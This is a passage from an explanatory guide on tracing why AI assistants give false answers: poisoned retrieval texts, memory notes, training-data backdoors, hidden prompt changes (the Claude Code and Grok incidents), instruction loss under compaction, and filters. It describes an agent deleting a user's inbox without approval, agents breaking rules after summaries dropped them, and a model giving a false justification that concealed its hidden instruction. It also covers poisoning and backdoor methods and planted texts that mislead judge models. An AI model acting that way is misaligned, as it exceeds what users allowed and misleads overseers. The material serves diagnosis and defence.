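For the customer with the camera, "the passages" must include the order record, because help pages don't show whether a particular refund has gone through.

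### Removing and replacing a document

Searching for pages that contain the false claim may not reveal what caused the answer. A page can contain the claim and have had no influence, or the model could have misread a page that doesn't contain it, for example by taking "we approve refunds within 14 days" as an approval. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, separate the sources that support a statement from those that caused the model to generate it. To find the causes, an investigator has to remove text and see how the answer changes.

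The simplest way is to remove one passage at a time, but a context of 98 sentences then takes 98 runs. ContextCite gets by with fewer. It removes random selections of sentences, about half of them each time, and computes how probable the original answer remains. It then fits a simple equation to the results:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₉₈v₉₈

Here p is the probability of the original answer, b is a constant, and each v is 1 if that sentence stayed in and 0 if it didn't. The fitted weight w is the sentence's score. Usually only a few sentences matter, so the fitting method pushes most weights to zero, and in one example 32 runs were enough for 98 sentences. But the method needs the probability of a given answer, which many hosted services don't report. A shop using such a service would have to count how often the false approval appears with and without each passage, which takes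 many more runs.

Random removal can also detect a cause that appears in more than one place. Suppose the old refund rule is on two pages and either one is enough to produce the false approval. Removing them one at a time changes nothing, so neither appears to be the cause. Removing a random half of the pages in each run leaves out both in about a quarter of the runs, and the approval disappears in those. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) works out how many model calls it takes to estimate the effect of removing each passage by itself, but even exact values would miss the duplicated rule.

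All these methods have trouble when the model already knows what the document says. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, trained three open models on a set of computer security texts and compared how four tracing methods ranked the same passages before and after training. Agreement between the rankings was between 0.34 and 0.56, where 1 means identical. Three of the four methods tended to give lower scores after training, because the model could now answer without the passage. They also adapted the methods to judge whether a passage's content had been in the training texts. The best result was 52% correct, where guessing would give 50%.

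If the false approval persists after the engineers remove the help page, the page may have been irrelevant, or the model may have a second source for the same claim. Replacing the text is often more informative than deleting it. The engineers can change "$500" on the page to an odd figure such as "$437" and ask the assistant for the limit. If the answer is $437, the figure comes from the page. If it is still $500, the figure comes from another page, a note, the system prompt or the model's training.

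Asking the assistant which page it used is quicker but much less reliable. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) distinguishes two errors in such reports: omitting a text that influenced the answer and naming one that didn't. In a test with planted documents, described below, the model missed 17% to 33% of the planted texts in six of the nine settings when asked to name its sources.

### Tracing planted text

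Removing passages from one recorded context may identify the page that caused one message. If an attacker planted several pages, the others are still in the index and could cause another false approval.

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGForensics, a system for finding all the poisoned texts. It starts with a question and the wrong answer that a user reported. It retrieves the five texts closest to the question and asks a language model whether each one is meant to induce that answer, regardless of whether the answer is true. It sets aside any that are and searches again until it has found five clean ones. In tests with three attacks on three collections of documents, it classified at least 97.4% of texts correctly.

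The system also includes a check for whether there was an attack at all. The operator removes the suspect texts and asks the question again. If the same wrong answer comes back, the cause is probably something else. The system can't trace attacks that aim for random errors instead of one chosen answer, because the wrong answer then has no clear connection to the planted text.

An overlapping team soon found a bigger weakness in RAGForensics. In *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested it on four attacks that make an assistant refuse to answer. On two collections, it missed between 54% and 87% of the planted texts, because instructions in those texts misled the language model that was supposed to judge them.

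Their replacement, RAGOrigin, finds planted texts by scoring them instead of asking a model for a verdict on each one. It ranks the collection by similarity to the question, then generates an answer from each successive group of five texts, stopping once half the groups do not produce the wrong answer. That usually leaves a few dozen candidates. Each gets three scores: its similarity to the question, how probable the question becomes when a model reads the text first, and how probable the wrong answer becomes. The system puts the scores on a common scale, averages them, splits the candidates into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group, and labels the high-scoring group as planted.

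Across five collections and nine attacks, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of clean texts and missed at most about 1% of planted ones. ContextCite, whose proposed uses include detecting such attacks, was right only 64–76% of the time on one of the collections.

These figures come from conditions that suit the method. The attacker normally planted five texts for each question, and the assistant read five, so planted text could fill the whole context. An attacker who changes one sentence on a genuine returns page leaves much less evidence. RAGOrigin's last step always produces a high group, even if every candidate is clean. The shop should therefore check that planted text is a reasonable explanation before it runs such a tool, and read the flagged pages before it deletes them.

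*Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) narrows the search from pages to the words within them. Its system, RAGCharacter, starts from a recorded trace, masks suspicious stretches of text, and replays the request to see whether the wrong answer depends on them. Cui and Liu tested it on two collections, five kinds of attack and six language models. In their benchmark, it best balanced finding the planted words against wrongly flagging others. This precision lets the shop remove one sentence and keep the rest of its returns policy. But the method depends on the log containing the exact text that the model read.

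### Notes that outlive their source

Removing a bad help page may not stop false answers if the product has a memory. Suppose the page leads the assistant to tell a customer, falsely, that a $480 refund is approved, and the product then saves "Refund of $480 approved" as a summary of the conversation. The shop removes the page the next day. A week later the customer asks again, the product loads the summary, and the assistant repeats the false approval. The engineers may mistakenly conclude that they removed the wrong page.

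After correcting a page, the shop should therefore search all notes saved since the bad content appeared on it, for both the claim and the link. This is much easier if each note records when it was saved, which conversation it came from and which documents were in the context then.

A note can also be stale, such as "customer is waiting for a refund" three months after the money arrived. The product can file a note under the wrong customer number, and the assistant will then mention purchases the customer never made, which is also a privacy breach. An attacker can also get the product to save a planted sentence as a note, which can then affect later answers even if the search never returns the original document again.

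If the product loads the notes every time, a memory fault can also appear in answers on unrelated subjects. To test for it, the engineers replay the request with and without the notes, keeping the documents the same. If the fault disappears without the notes, they restore the notes one by one. They should also add the suspect note to a test account's context. If the false approval appears there too, the note is enough to cause it without the customer's wording or history.

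### What training leaves behind

When neither the documents nor the notes contain the claim, the model either learned it or made it up. Replaying the question with an empty context shows whether the model can produce the claim unaided, but not whether it learned or invented it. Repeating the replay can give a hint, because an invented web address tends to vary from run to run, while one that comes back letter for letter in many runs is more likely to be learned. If someone registered the linked site after the model's training data ended, the model can't have learned the address from that data.

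The shop can't search the provider's training data. But if it has trained the model further on its own support conversations, it can search those and run the same request on the original model for comparison.

Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can get somewhat further. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models old Wikipedia passages that they had probably seen in training and newer ones that they probably hadn't. They then compared the models' internal states with and without each passage. Their method correctly ranked pairs of one old and one new passage 71–95% of the time, depending on the model, while measures based on the probability of the text reached at most 60%. The method detects whether a passage was in the training data, but it doesn't show whether a particular answer came from the supplied passage or from the model's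 memory, and Yu, Xing and colleagues caution against using it for that.

An attacker can also plant content in training data, and may need surprisingly little of it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents compromised models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights) to a similar degree, although the largest models had more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. If each poisoned document had 1,000 tokens, 250 of them would make up about one millionth of the largest set.

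The result may not carry over to everyday false answers. The experiments planted backdoors, which are behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. If the trigger appears nowhere else in the training data, the poisoned documents have no competition, whereas documents meant to make a model repeat a false claim about a subject compete with every accurate document on it. The experimenters also put the documents into the training data themselves, while a real attacker has to get them past whatever selection the provider applies. And 13 billion parameters is small compared with the leading models, so it is an extrapolation to assume that 250 documents would be enough to poison those.

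### Did Russia groom the chatbots?

A public dispute in 2025 depended on these distinctions between training and retrieval, and between planted and missing content. It concerned Pravda, a network of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. According to The Decoder, NewsGuard had tested ten chatbots with 15 false stories.

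NewsGuard and others saw a deliberate campaign, which became known as "LLM grooming". Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) cites an earlier warning from the American Sunlight Project that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers. Accounts differed on how the articles reached the chatbots. The Alliance for Securing Democracy wrote that they enter the training data. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) quotes NewsGuard accusing the network of "deliberately infiltrating the retrieved data" of chatbots. Removing the sites from search results would stop the claims if they come through retrieval, but not if they come through training.

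Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested a different explanation, data voids. A data void is a subject on which reliable sources have published little, so a search returns whatever there is. On 22 April 2025, the researchers put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, four times per chatbot in each city, and got 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Pravda sites were cited in 34 answers (8%), nearly all from Copilot, and four of those 34 used the site to support the claim.

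The strongest evidence for data voids comes from comparing the prompts that led to citations with those that didn't. Five prompts taken from NewsGuard's report produced 14 citations. Another five, which closely matched obscure Pravda stories, produced 20. The remaining three, about well-known false claims that reputable media had already debunked, produced none. Alyukov and colleagues argue that if the network had influenced the chatbots broadly, its sites should have appeared in response to those prompts too.

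That comparison rests on far fewer than 416 independent observations, because a chatbot's citations hardly varied when it received the same prompt again. The 96 answers to the well-known claims amount to little more than three prompts tried on four chatbots. Alyukov and colleagues call their study preliminary and don't claim that it generalises. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full prompts or scoring rules, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it. Those choices, or the different chatbots and dates, could explain much of the gap between 33% and 5%. UTS (2025), an Australian university, informally retested some of NewsGuard's prompts and found no Pravda sources, but described the retest as anecdotal.

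The two explanations can also both be true. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025), by one of the people behind NewsGuard's report, argues that propagandists exploit such gaps. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could do this, but doubt that Pravda does, because it republishes material on popular and obscure subjects alike. This is a reasonable argument against careful targeting but a weaker one against flooding, since a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many gaps without targeting them.

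Different observations would bear on each part of the dispute:

| Observation | What it would support |
|---|---|
| The claim persists with web search turned off, and an older model doesn't produce it | The model learned it in training |
| The claim appears only with search on, and the answer cites the site | Retrieval |
| The claim disappears once reliable articles on the subject are online | A data void |
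| The claim also appears on subjects with plenty of reliable coverage | The network is outcompeting good sources |
| Internal plans, or pages written to match likely questions to chatbots | Deliberate seeding |

Alyukov and colleagues used the chatbots' web interfaces, so their results can't separate what a model learned in training from what it retrieved through search. The citations show that retrieval supplied some of the pages, but an answer that repeats a claim without a source could have come from either. A stronger test would take a few hundred poorly covered false claims, publish accurate articles about a random half of them, and ask the chatbots all the questions again with search on and off. If false answers became rarer only for the covered half, and only with search on, the gaps in coverage would be part of the cause. The chatbots' answers couldn't show whether the people who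 run the network meant to exploit those gaps.

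## Testing the prompt and the code that assembles it

If neither the help pages nor the customer's notes explain the false approval, the shop's engineers should look at the instructions. Everyone will suspect the system prompt, which a support manager edited on the morning of the refund message, but it is only one of several hidden things that shape an answer, and probably the easiest to inspect.

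### What the customer doesn't see

The request that reached the model held far more than the customer's question, including settings that aren't text at all.

| Hidden part | What it does | How it could lead to the refund message |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Gives standing instructions | A line tells the assistant to confirm refunds |
| Persona and style settings | Set the tone, length and language | "Be brief and reassuring" discourages an explanation that the refund is pending |
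| Reasoning effort | Sets how much the model works through before it answers | At low effort, the model skips a comparison with the order record |
| Template | Joins the parts and marks where each begins | An update adds an old block of instructions |
| Trimming rules | Delete or summarise old conversation when it gets long | The summary omits "never promise a refund" |

A small edit to a prompt can change behaviour it wasn't meant to affect. *Ensuring Reproducibility in Generative AI Systems for General Use Cases* (2025) added one line, "Please write as concisely as possible", to the system prompts of several models. The answers became more concise, but correctness fell by 1.7 percentage points on average.

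Instructions about style may have more effect than instructions about safety. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) examined the internal processing of 17 language models and found that persona and format instructions changed it deeply, while safety instructions barely changed it. Deeper changes tended to go with larger effects on behaviour (a correlation of 0.76). The largest model had 72 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for leading models. Still, the shop should suspect a line about sounding friendly as readily as a line about refunds.

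### Three changes to Claude Code

In early March 2026 Anthropic began investigating reports that Claude's answers had got worse. Its April postmortem traces the reports to three changes in Claude Code, the Claude Agent SDK (a toolkit for building agents) and Claude Cowork (an agent for office work). Companies that called the models directly through the API didn't have the problem.

| Change | In effect (2026) | Models | What users noticed |
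|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Less intelligent answers |
| Repeated clearing of earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

Anthropic made the first change to Claude Code deliberately. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen, so the company lowered the default effort to medium. In its tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. A notice in the product explained the change, and later versions made the setting easier to find, but most users kept the default. Anthropic reversed the change after users complained.

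The second change contained a bug. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation history, so on later turns the model has a record of why it made each edit. The servers also keep a processed copy of the conversation, called a cache, so that they don't have to reprocess all of it on the next turn. After an hour without activity that copy is gone, and the servers have to process the whole conversation again. To reduce that work, Anthropic decided to clear old reasoning once, when the user came back. Because of the bug, the product cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current step disappeared.

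The same bug made the cache useless, because requests no longer matched the stored copy. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that usage limits were running out too fast. An investigator who sorted complaints by symptom would have put these in a different group.

The third change was an instruction in the new system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. It was added because Opus 4.7 tended to write at length. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm.

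Together, the changes looked like a general decline because each affected different users at different times. A user who had manually set the effort to high and never left a session idle would have noticed nothing until 16 April, while one who kept the default and left sessions open overnight could have seen two separate declines in March. From 10 to 16 April, none of the three faults was active for users who had installed the fix. At first, Anthropic couldn't distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback.

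Two unrelated experiments then hid the clearing bug from Anthropic's own staff. One, which ran only inside the company, changed how the servers queued messages. The other changed how the product displayed reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. It took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The faulty code had already passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test.

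In its postmortem, Anthropic describes sessions left idle for an hour as a corner case. Willison (2026) had 11 such sessions open when he read it, and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new ones. A test that always starts a new session would miss faults that appear only after a session has been idle.

Anthropic found the effect of the length limits through ablation, removing lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each one. It used a wider set of evaluations than before the release. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the limits. Anthropic doesn't say how many evaluations it ran, and the more a team runs, the more likely one is to drop by chance. A similar drop on two models makes chance a less likely explanation. Anthropic also says that the limits caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, so the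 same sentence might be harmless in another product.

Users also had some evidence. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files, which found that Claude had begun editing code sooner, after reading less of it. Such records can show when behaviour changed, but not which hidden setting was responsible. InfoQ also reports that one user still found instructions to be brief in the prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. The user wrote a script to counteract them and got better results. InfoQ takes this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the support is weak because the script countered five different problems at once.

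### Instructions that disappear from long conversations

Claude Code lost old reasoning through a bug, but many products discard old text on purpose because a model can read only a limited amount at once. When a conversation approaches that limit, the product often has a model summarise it, deletes the original and continues from the summary. This is called compaction. If the summary omits an instruction, that instruction no longer has any effect.

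In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent built with OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete and wait for her approval. According to Goldman (2026), the agent deleted her entire inbox, although the same procedure had worked for weeks in a test inbox. In a post that Willison quotes, Yue explained that the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost her instruction. She wasn't certain this was the whole cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find, but might have missed one.

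Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, staged a similar task 100 times with an open model. The agent never deleted anything without approval before compaction, but it did in 30 sessions afterwards. The instruction to wait remained in 25 of the 100 summaries. The agent deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions with those summaries (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%).

Wang and colleagues then repeated the instruction just after compaction, with the same summaries and mailboxes, and the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. The missing instruction therefore explains much of the damage, but probably not all of it. In one session they describe, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them.

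A cleaner test restores the missing line to the summary and changes nothing else. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, ran this test on the model GLM-5.1. The agent broke a company rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted the rule, and in none when the rule was restored. The agent also never broke the rule when given a long, unsummarised conversation, so length alone wasn't the cause.

Chen also varied which model wrote the summary and which one acted on it. The three models tested broke the rules in 7% to 13% of runs with summaries by GLM, and in 33% to 93% with summaries by DeepSeek. Each combination had only 15 runs, and Chen kept the summaries very short, so the exact rates won't apply to other products. But if the shop uses a second, cheaper model for summaries, its engineers should test that model too. They should also check where each rule is stored. In Chen's tests, compaction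 did not affect rules in the system prompt, which the software kept intact, but it often removed rules in a user's message, a memory note or a tool result.

A team that measures only how well its agent completes tasks may not notice when summaries drop instructions. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave recent models long programming jobs with three rules against cheating. The first summary dropped about one of the three rules on average, yet scores often stayed the same. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, but about 36% of those about how to work or what to leave alone. "Don't promise a refund before the order record confirms it" is an instruction of the second kind.

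Salle and colleagues also tried removing earlier reasoning before each summary. On a test of reproducing research papers, GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43, but Opus 4.6 showed no clear loss. This is consistent with Anthropic's finding about Opus 4.6, because the bug removed reasoning on every turn, while the experiment removed it only before summaries. A trimming rule that is safe for one model may still harm another, so the shop should retest its rules whenever it changes models.

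### What outsiders could verify about Grok

On 14 May 2025 Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in answers to unrelated questions on the social network X. It did so when asked about a photo of a dog and about a baseball player's performance, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). A New York Times reporter documented the replies, and CNBC and Gizmodo independently confirmed the pattern.

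xAI gave its explanation late the next day. In the statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide*, the company said that a change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. By then, as Cheddar reported, the replies had disappeared from X, so outsiders had to rely on the copies they had saved. VentureBeat noted that xAI hadn't said who made the change, exactly what it was or how it got past review. Gizmodo suspected Musk but acknowledged that it had no proof.

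The public evidence fits xAI's account. The replies started suddenly and returned to one subject whatever the question, as they would if an instruction had been added to every context. But a faulty template or an extra document inserted into every request could have produced the same pattern. Only the text of the changed prompt could show which explanation is right, and xAI didn't release it. The company did promise to publish its system prompts from then on.

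Those published prompts misled people two months later. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI had recently added a line to Grok's published instructions telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. Fortune (2025) had linked the new instructions to a rightward shift in Grok's answers, and NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that the behaviour appeared to stem from them. This diagnosis was reasonable because the change was recent and relevant. xAI removed the line the same day.

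xAI's later statement blamed different text. According to the passages in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a code update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July had added a set of old instructions to Grok's prompt, where they stayed for 16 hours. xAI ran ablations and picked out three passages. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The other two told it to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. Neither of those mentions politics, but in a thread full of extremist posts, matching the tone means writing another one.

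Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noted that the passage about offending people doesn't appear in the history of xAI's published prompts. That fits xAI's explanation that separate code had added it, but it also means outsiders couldn't confirm it was ever there. xAI's statement also omits the ablation results, such as how often Grok produced hateful replies with and without each passage. Because xAI removed both the published line and the old instructions, the fact that the hateful replies stopped doesn't show how much each contributed.

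xAI said the cause was independent of the underlying model. But on 12 July Musk wrote that he had spent hours on the system prompt and that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (Maginative, 2025). Both statements could be true if the old instructions brought out something the model had learned in training. Deleting the instructions would then stop these replies, but another prompt might bring them back.

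The New York Times later ran a test that outsiders can do. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through its API, each time with a system prompt that xAI had used at some point. By the 11 July version, the answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions. A business version without these prompts was much more neutral. The test shows that the published instructions affected political answers, but it didn't cover the unpublished ones or conversations with extremists on X.

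The name "MechaHitler" then reappeared, this time from retrieved data. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that Grok 4 had no surname, so when asked for one it searched the internet and found posts about the July incident. An engineer who saw the name again could easily have concluded that the old instructions had returned. xAI dealt with the problem by adding a line to a separate template file, telling Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity.

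### Compare, restore, then bypass the product

The shop's engineers should first compare the complete request behind the refund message with a good one from before the trouble began, using the same question and order record. They need the assembled request because the prompt on the settings page may not match what the model received. In the July Grok case, the published prompt lacked the lines that xAI blamed. For Claude Code, comparing system prompts would have found only the length limits. The effort level was a setting sent alongside the text, and a separate option told the API to discard old reasoning, so a log of the conversation alone could have looked complete.

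The comparison produces a list of differences, which the engineers then test by restoring the old values. With 16 differences, they can restore half, see whether the fault remains, and keep halving the possible causes until one is left after four rounds. This works if one change is responsible. If the fault needs two changes together, restoring either half may stop it. If either of two changes can cause the fault alone, restoring only one may not stop it, as with the old refund rule on two help pages. Testing every pair would take 120 comparisons, each with enough replays to detect a rare fault.

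Testing whole sections of the prompt first is often quicker. *From Monolithic to Modular* (2026) did this with software-optimised prompts on five sets of test questions. Restoring the original task wording lowered scores by 0.10 on average, while restoring the original background information lowered them by only 0.003. The same method applies to a customer-service prompt, though its weak points may be different.

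When the engineers suspect one line, they should test it in both the current prompt and the old one. Removing the manager's new line from the current prompt shows whether the fault depends on it, and adding it to the old prompt shows whether it is enough to cause the fault. If removing the line stops the false approvals but adding it to the old prompt doesn't produce them, something else that changed is also involved. The engineers shouldn't add a new instruction such as "never approve refunds" during these tests, because an instruction can suppress a fault that the prompt didn't cause, as OpenAI's emergency edit for GPT-4o showed.

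The last test is to call the model directly, without the product around it. One version sends only the customer's question, and the other sends the full recorded context and settings.

| Result | What it rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| The request matches the last good one, including settings | A recent change to the prompt, template or trimming rules | A changed model or server, a filter or plug-in, or an old instruction that a new model handles differently |
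| Restoring one line stops the fault | That the line played no part | A second change that the line needs |
| The bare question gives a good answer | A fault that the model shows without any help | Everything the product adds |
| The full context reproduces the fault | That the fault needs a filter or plug-in acting on the finished answer | The model, the prompt, or data in the context |
| The full context doesn't reproduce it in enough runs | That this context and these settings are enough on their own | A filter, a plug-in, or a server fault that has since gone |

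People often run only the bare question, which is the less informative version because it removes the system prompt, documents, notes and tools all at once. A good answer then doesn't show which of them was at fault. The settings also have to match. Someone who compared Claude Code at medium effort with a direct call at high effort would have seen a difference even if the two contexts were identical.

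### Asking the model about its own instructions

If the shop asks the assistant what its instructions are, or why it approved the refund, the reply is more generated text. Nothing guarantees that it matches the instructions or the process that produced the first answer. The shop doesn't need to ask for the prompt, because it can read it in its own logs. Outsiders without access to those logs do ask, with mixed results.

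*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) needed the system prompts of several chatbots, but Gemini 2.5 Flash only repeated the request the researchers had just typed. They got further by asking for one line at a time, though they described the result as an approximation. In the Grok 4 Heavy case, a user asked the model whether it was hiding its prompt because of explicit instructions, and it answered yes. Willison later suggested that the website may instead have failed to display certain markers in the text, or that the model may have searched the web and found the prompt of the ordinary Grok 4.

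A model's explanation of a particular answer can be even less reliable. In an example from *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), a hidden system prompt led DeepSeek-R1 to leave Abraham Lincoln off a list. The model's reasoning trace mentioned the instruction, but when asked why Lincoln was missing, the model gave a historical justification and didn't mention the instruction. If the shop's assistant explained the false approval by citing a generous returns policy, that explanation could be just as unrelated to the cause.

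Sometimes a suspicious line that users find is real. In February 2025 users pointed out that Grok's prompt, which they could view at the time, contained an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation, and an xAI engineer confirmed it (Fortune, 2025). The May case is less clear. Several of Grok's replies included the claim that it had been told to treat "white genocide" as real, but the supposed copy of its temporary prompt that circulated came from Grok itself. The Decoder used that copy to suggest that general scepticism of "mainstream narratives" had also led Grok to question the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. That would be an example of an instruction affecting a distant subject, but xAI never confirmed the wording.

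An outsider can still use a recited prompt as a lead. They can ask for it again in several new sessions, with web search off and without suggesting an answer, to see whether the text stays the same. They can then add the suspicious line to a direct call to the model and count how often the odd behaviour appears with and without it. If the behaviour appears only with the line, the line could have caused the incident, but only the company's record of the assembled context can show that the line was there.

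## Testing the filter

If the full recorded context doesn't reproduce the refund message, something outside the model, such as a filter, may have written or changed it. Some filters are lists of forbidden words. Others are classifiers, which score each text and act on anything above a threshold. The shop may run its own filters and also depend on the provider's, which it often can't inspect.

### Five ways a filter changes what the customer reads

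| What the filter does | Example in the shop | Why people blame the model |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks harmless content | A question about "shooting" a wedding gets "I can't help with that" | It reads like a refusal by the model |
| Misses harmful content | The false approval and its link pass the link check | The model wrote the text, so nobody asks about the check |
| Rewrites the request | The filter strips the order number as personal data, so the assistant describes refunds in general | The assistant seems to have ignored the question |
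| Cuts off or replaces the answer | A stock reply approves the refund | The stock reply appears under the assistant's name |
| Sends the request to another model | A customer sounds desperate about money, and a different model answers | The assistant's tone and knowledge suddenly change |

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT would not produce the name "David Mayer". According to a report in the AI Incident Database, it stopped partway through its answer, erased the text it had already displayed and showed an error message. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) listed five other names that had the same effect, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and the law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain.

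Several clues pointed to a filter. The names stopped ChatGPT consistently and in any context, while a model's answers usually vary. A model also can't delete words that the product has already put on the screen. Ars Technica and Willison (2024) both noted that the names caused no trouble in OpenAI's API. The API test would have been weaker evidence by itself, because it also bypasses ChatGPT's system prompt, which could have contained an instruction to avoid a name.

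OpenAI first said only that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. It later said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it removed that block but kept the others. When The New York Times asked ChatGPT about the problem for *Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name?* (2024), it replied, "I'm not sure what happened there!" A model has no record of what separate code does to its answers unless someone puts one in its context.

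The blocks on the other names probably had more to do with the model's false statements. In 2023 ChatGPT falsely claimed that Hood had gone to prison for bribery, and OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements after he threatened to sue. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment scandal about Turley. Ars Technica inferred that complaints like these led to the blocks, but OpenAI didn't confirm it. The explanation doesn't fit every case, since the name of Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation, caused no error, and Zittrain said he had never asked for a block. If the inference is right, deleting the filter would have brought the false accusations back.

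The filter also let outsiders interrupt other people's chats. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, hid the name "David Mayer" in faint type in a picture of a maths problem, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture. A user who didn't notice the name might well have concluded that the model couldn't do the maths.

### Gemini's altered images

In February 2024 Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people. Raghavan (2024) acknowledged in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that some images had been inaccurate or offensive, and described two faults. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but hadn't allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as those about a particular historical setting. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests entirely.

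Raghavan's word "tuned" could describe a change to a filter or to a model. Gemini's image feature used a separate model, Imagen 2, so a filter could have added words such as "of various ethnicities" to a request before passing it on. Google could also have trained the preference into a model. His account therefore doesn't confirm the popular explanation that Gemini rewrote people's requests. The text that reached Imagen 2 would show whether it did. If that text contained the extra words, Google could fix the fault by changing a rule, but if it matched the user's request, the remedy might be more training.

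### When a safety system changes the model

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced on 2 September that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Later that month, after strong reactions from GPT-4o users, OpenAI's Nick Turley confirmed that a test had begun. He said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the system switched models one message at a time and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. Heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* pointed out that people might not notice the switch, and that OpenAI hadn't made clear how sensitive a topic had to be to trigger it.

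Asking ChatGPT which model is active is an imperfect test. Routing works message by message, so the question may go to the usual model even if another one wrote the previous reply. Dates can also mislead. On 3 October OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to distress, according to the *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). A more careful reply the following week could therefore have resulted from the routing or from the update.

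The content of a message triggers these switches, unlike the silent model changes described earlier, so a colleague who asks the same endpoint about the weather will see nothing unusual.

A safeguard on Claude Fable 5 was even harder to detect. When Anthropic released the model in June 2026, the system could visibly switch requests about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model. But *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that for some requests about building advanced AI, the system deliberately limited the quality of Fable's answers without telling the user. Anthropic estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. A developer who got a poor answer would naturally have concluded that Fable was bad at the task, and a benchmark of such tasks would have measured the combined performance of the model and the safeguard.

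Anthropic apologised after a backlash and made the safeguard visible. In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes, it said that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them, while invisible ones can target requests more narrowly. That is a legitimate security argument, but a deployer cannot diagnose answers affected by an invisible safeguard. Visibility can also vary between products. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes using GPT-5.2 for requests that may pose a cybersecurity risk, with notices at first only in a test version of its command-line programming tool, Codex CLI.

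### Why most blocks can be mistakes

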